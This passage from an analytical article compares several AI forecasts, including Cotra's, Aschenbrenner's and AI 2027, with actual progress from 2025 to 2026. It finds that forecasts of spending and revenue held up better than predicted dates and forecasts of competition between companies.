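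| AI 2027, 2025 | Descriptions of agents mostly right | 65% of the predicted pace, later 70% to 90% | One company well ahead: wrong | Limited use of early agents: right; growing public attention: wrong on the chosen survey | The forecasters |

The forecasts erred in both directions. Kurzweil's predictions for 2009 and 2019 mostly set dates that were too early. Cotra's forecast and the tournament's, the two from before ChatGPT that relied on formal estimates, predicted slower progress than occurred. The two from 2024 and 2025 predicted somewhat faster progress than occurred on several measures, though the latest evidence is more favorable to them.

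One explanation is that forecasters adjusted to what had just happened. In 2020 and 2022 they underestimated how quickly language models would improve, while Aschenbrenner's forecast and AI 2027 followed two years of surprisingly fast progress. But the later forecasts also came from different people. Aschenbrenner and Kokotajlo became well known partly because they expected fast progress, and forecasts by prominent skeptics from 2024 would presumably show errors in the other direction. All five forecasts concern the same few years of one technology, so a single surprise can make several of them wrong.

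The AI 2027 team's later forecasts are a better test, because the same people were responding to the same events. When the scenario came out, Kokotajlo's median for the start of the rapid acceleration was 2028. By early 2026, after a year of seemingly slow progress, he didn't expect AI to automate coding until late 2029. In April he moved that forecast to mid-2028, according to the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026). In November he and his colleagues all predicted that AI able to replace a company's human researchers, a harder milestone, would probably arrive in 2027. They had pushed their forecasts later just before evidence of faster progress appeared. It is admirable that they published each change, but forecasts that move by two years within one year are too unstable for plans that depend on the date being right.

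Forecasters can also overestimate some measures of AI progress and underestimate others in the same year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyzes a survey that AI Digest ran for 2025. Participants expected a top score of 88% on the SWE-bench test by December, but the actual top score was 81%. They also expected only about half the revenue that the leading AI companies went on to earn. Cotra found a similar split in August 2026 when she reviewed ten tasks she had forecast in January. AI was far ahead of her predictions in mathematics, but no AI was close to organizing a wedding. Overall, she thought AI was reaching her milestones 30% to 50% faster than she had expected.

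### Spending was easier to foresee than rivalry

Financial forecasts have done well. Cotra's spending forecast was close, four years before the largest data centers were built, and Aschenbrenner's investment predictions were too low. Kokotajlo and colleagues expected the leading company to have $18 billion in annualized revenue at the end of 2025, and OpenAI had about $20 billion. For 2026 they expected $55 billion. OpenAI has fallen just short, with $50 billion, although newspapers reported $70 billion in September. Axios later found that the higher figure counted sales through partners in full, as Anthropic does, so whether OpenAI has beaten the forecast depends on the accounting method. Anthropic had about $20 billion in the spring and had been growing tenfold a year, so it may also have passed $55 billion.

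Forecasts of company valuations were less accurate. In the scenario, the leading company is worth $500 billion in June 2025, two months after publication, but OpenAI did not reach that valuation until October.

The forecasters had more trouble predicting competition between companies and the role of governments. Kokotajlo and colleagues put OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of its rivals, but in early 2026 they estimated that the best American company led by no more than two months. They also expected China's government to merge the country's AI projects by mid-2026, and in August they conceded that this apparently hadn't happened. They were much more accurate about the gap between the two countries. Their scenario has the best Chinese models about six months behind, and one comparison of test results put the gap at four months. Aschenbrenner wrongly predicted that open models would fade.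 Like Kokotajlo and colleagues in their forecast of OpenBrain's lead, he assumed that leading developers could keep their advances to themselves.

To predict spending and revenue, these forecasters mostly extended measured growth trends, a method that did well in the backtests. Rivalry depends on whether competitors can copy an advance and on what governments decide, and there was no comparable trend to extend for either. The forecasts of the industry's size were therefore more accurate than the predicted dates, but the forecasts of who would lead it and how many rivals would keep up were not.
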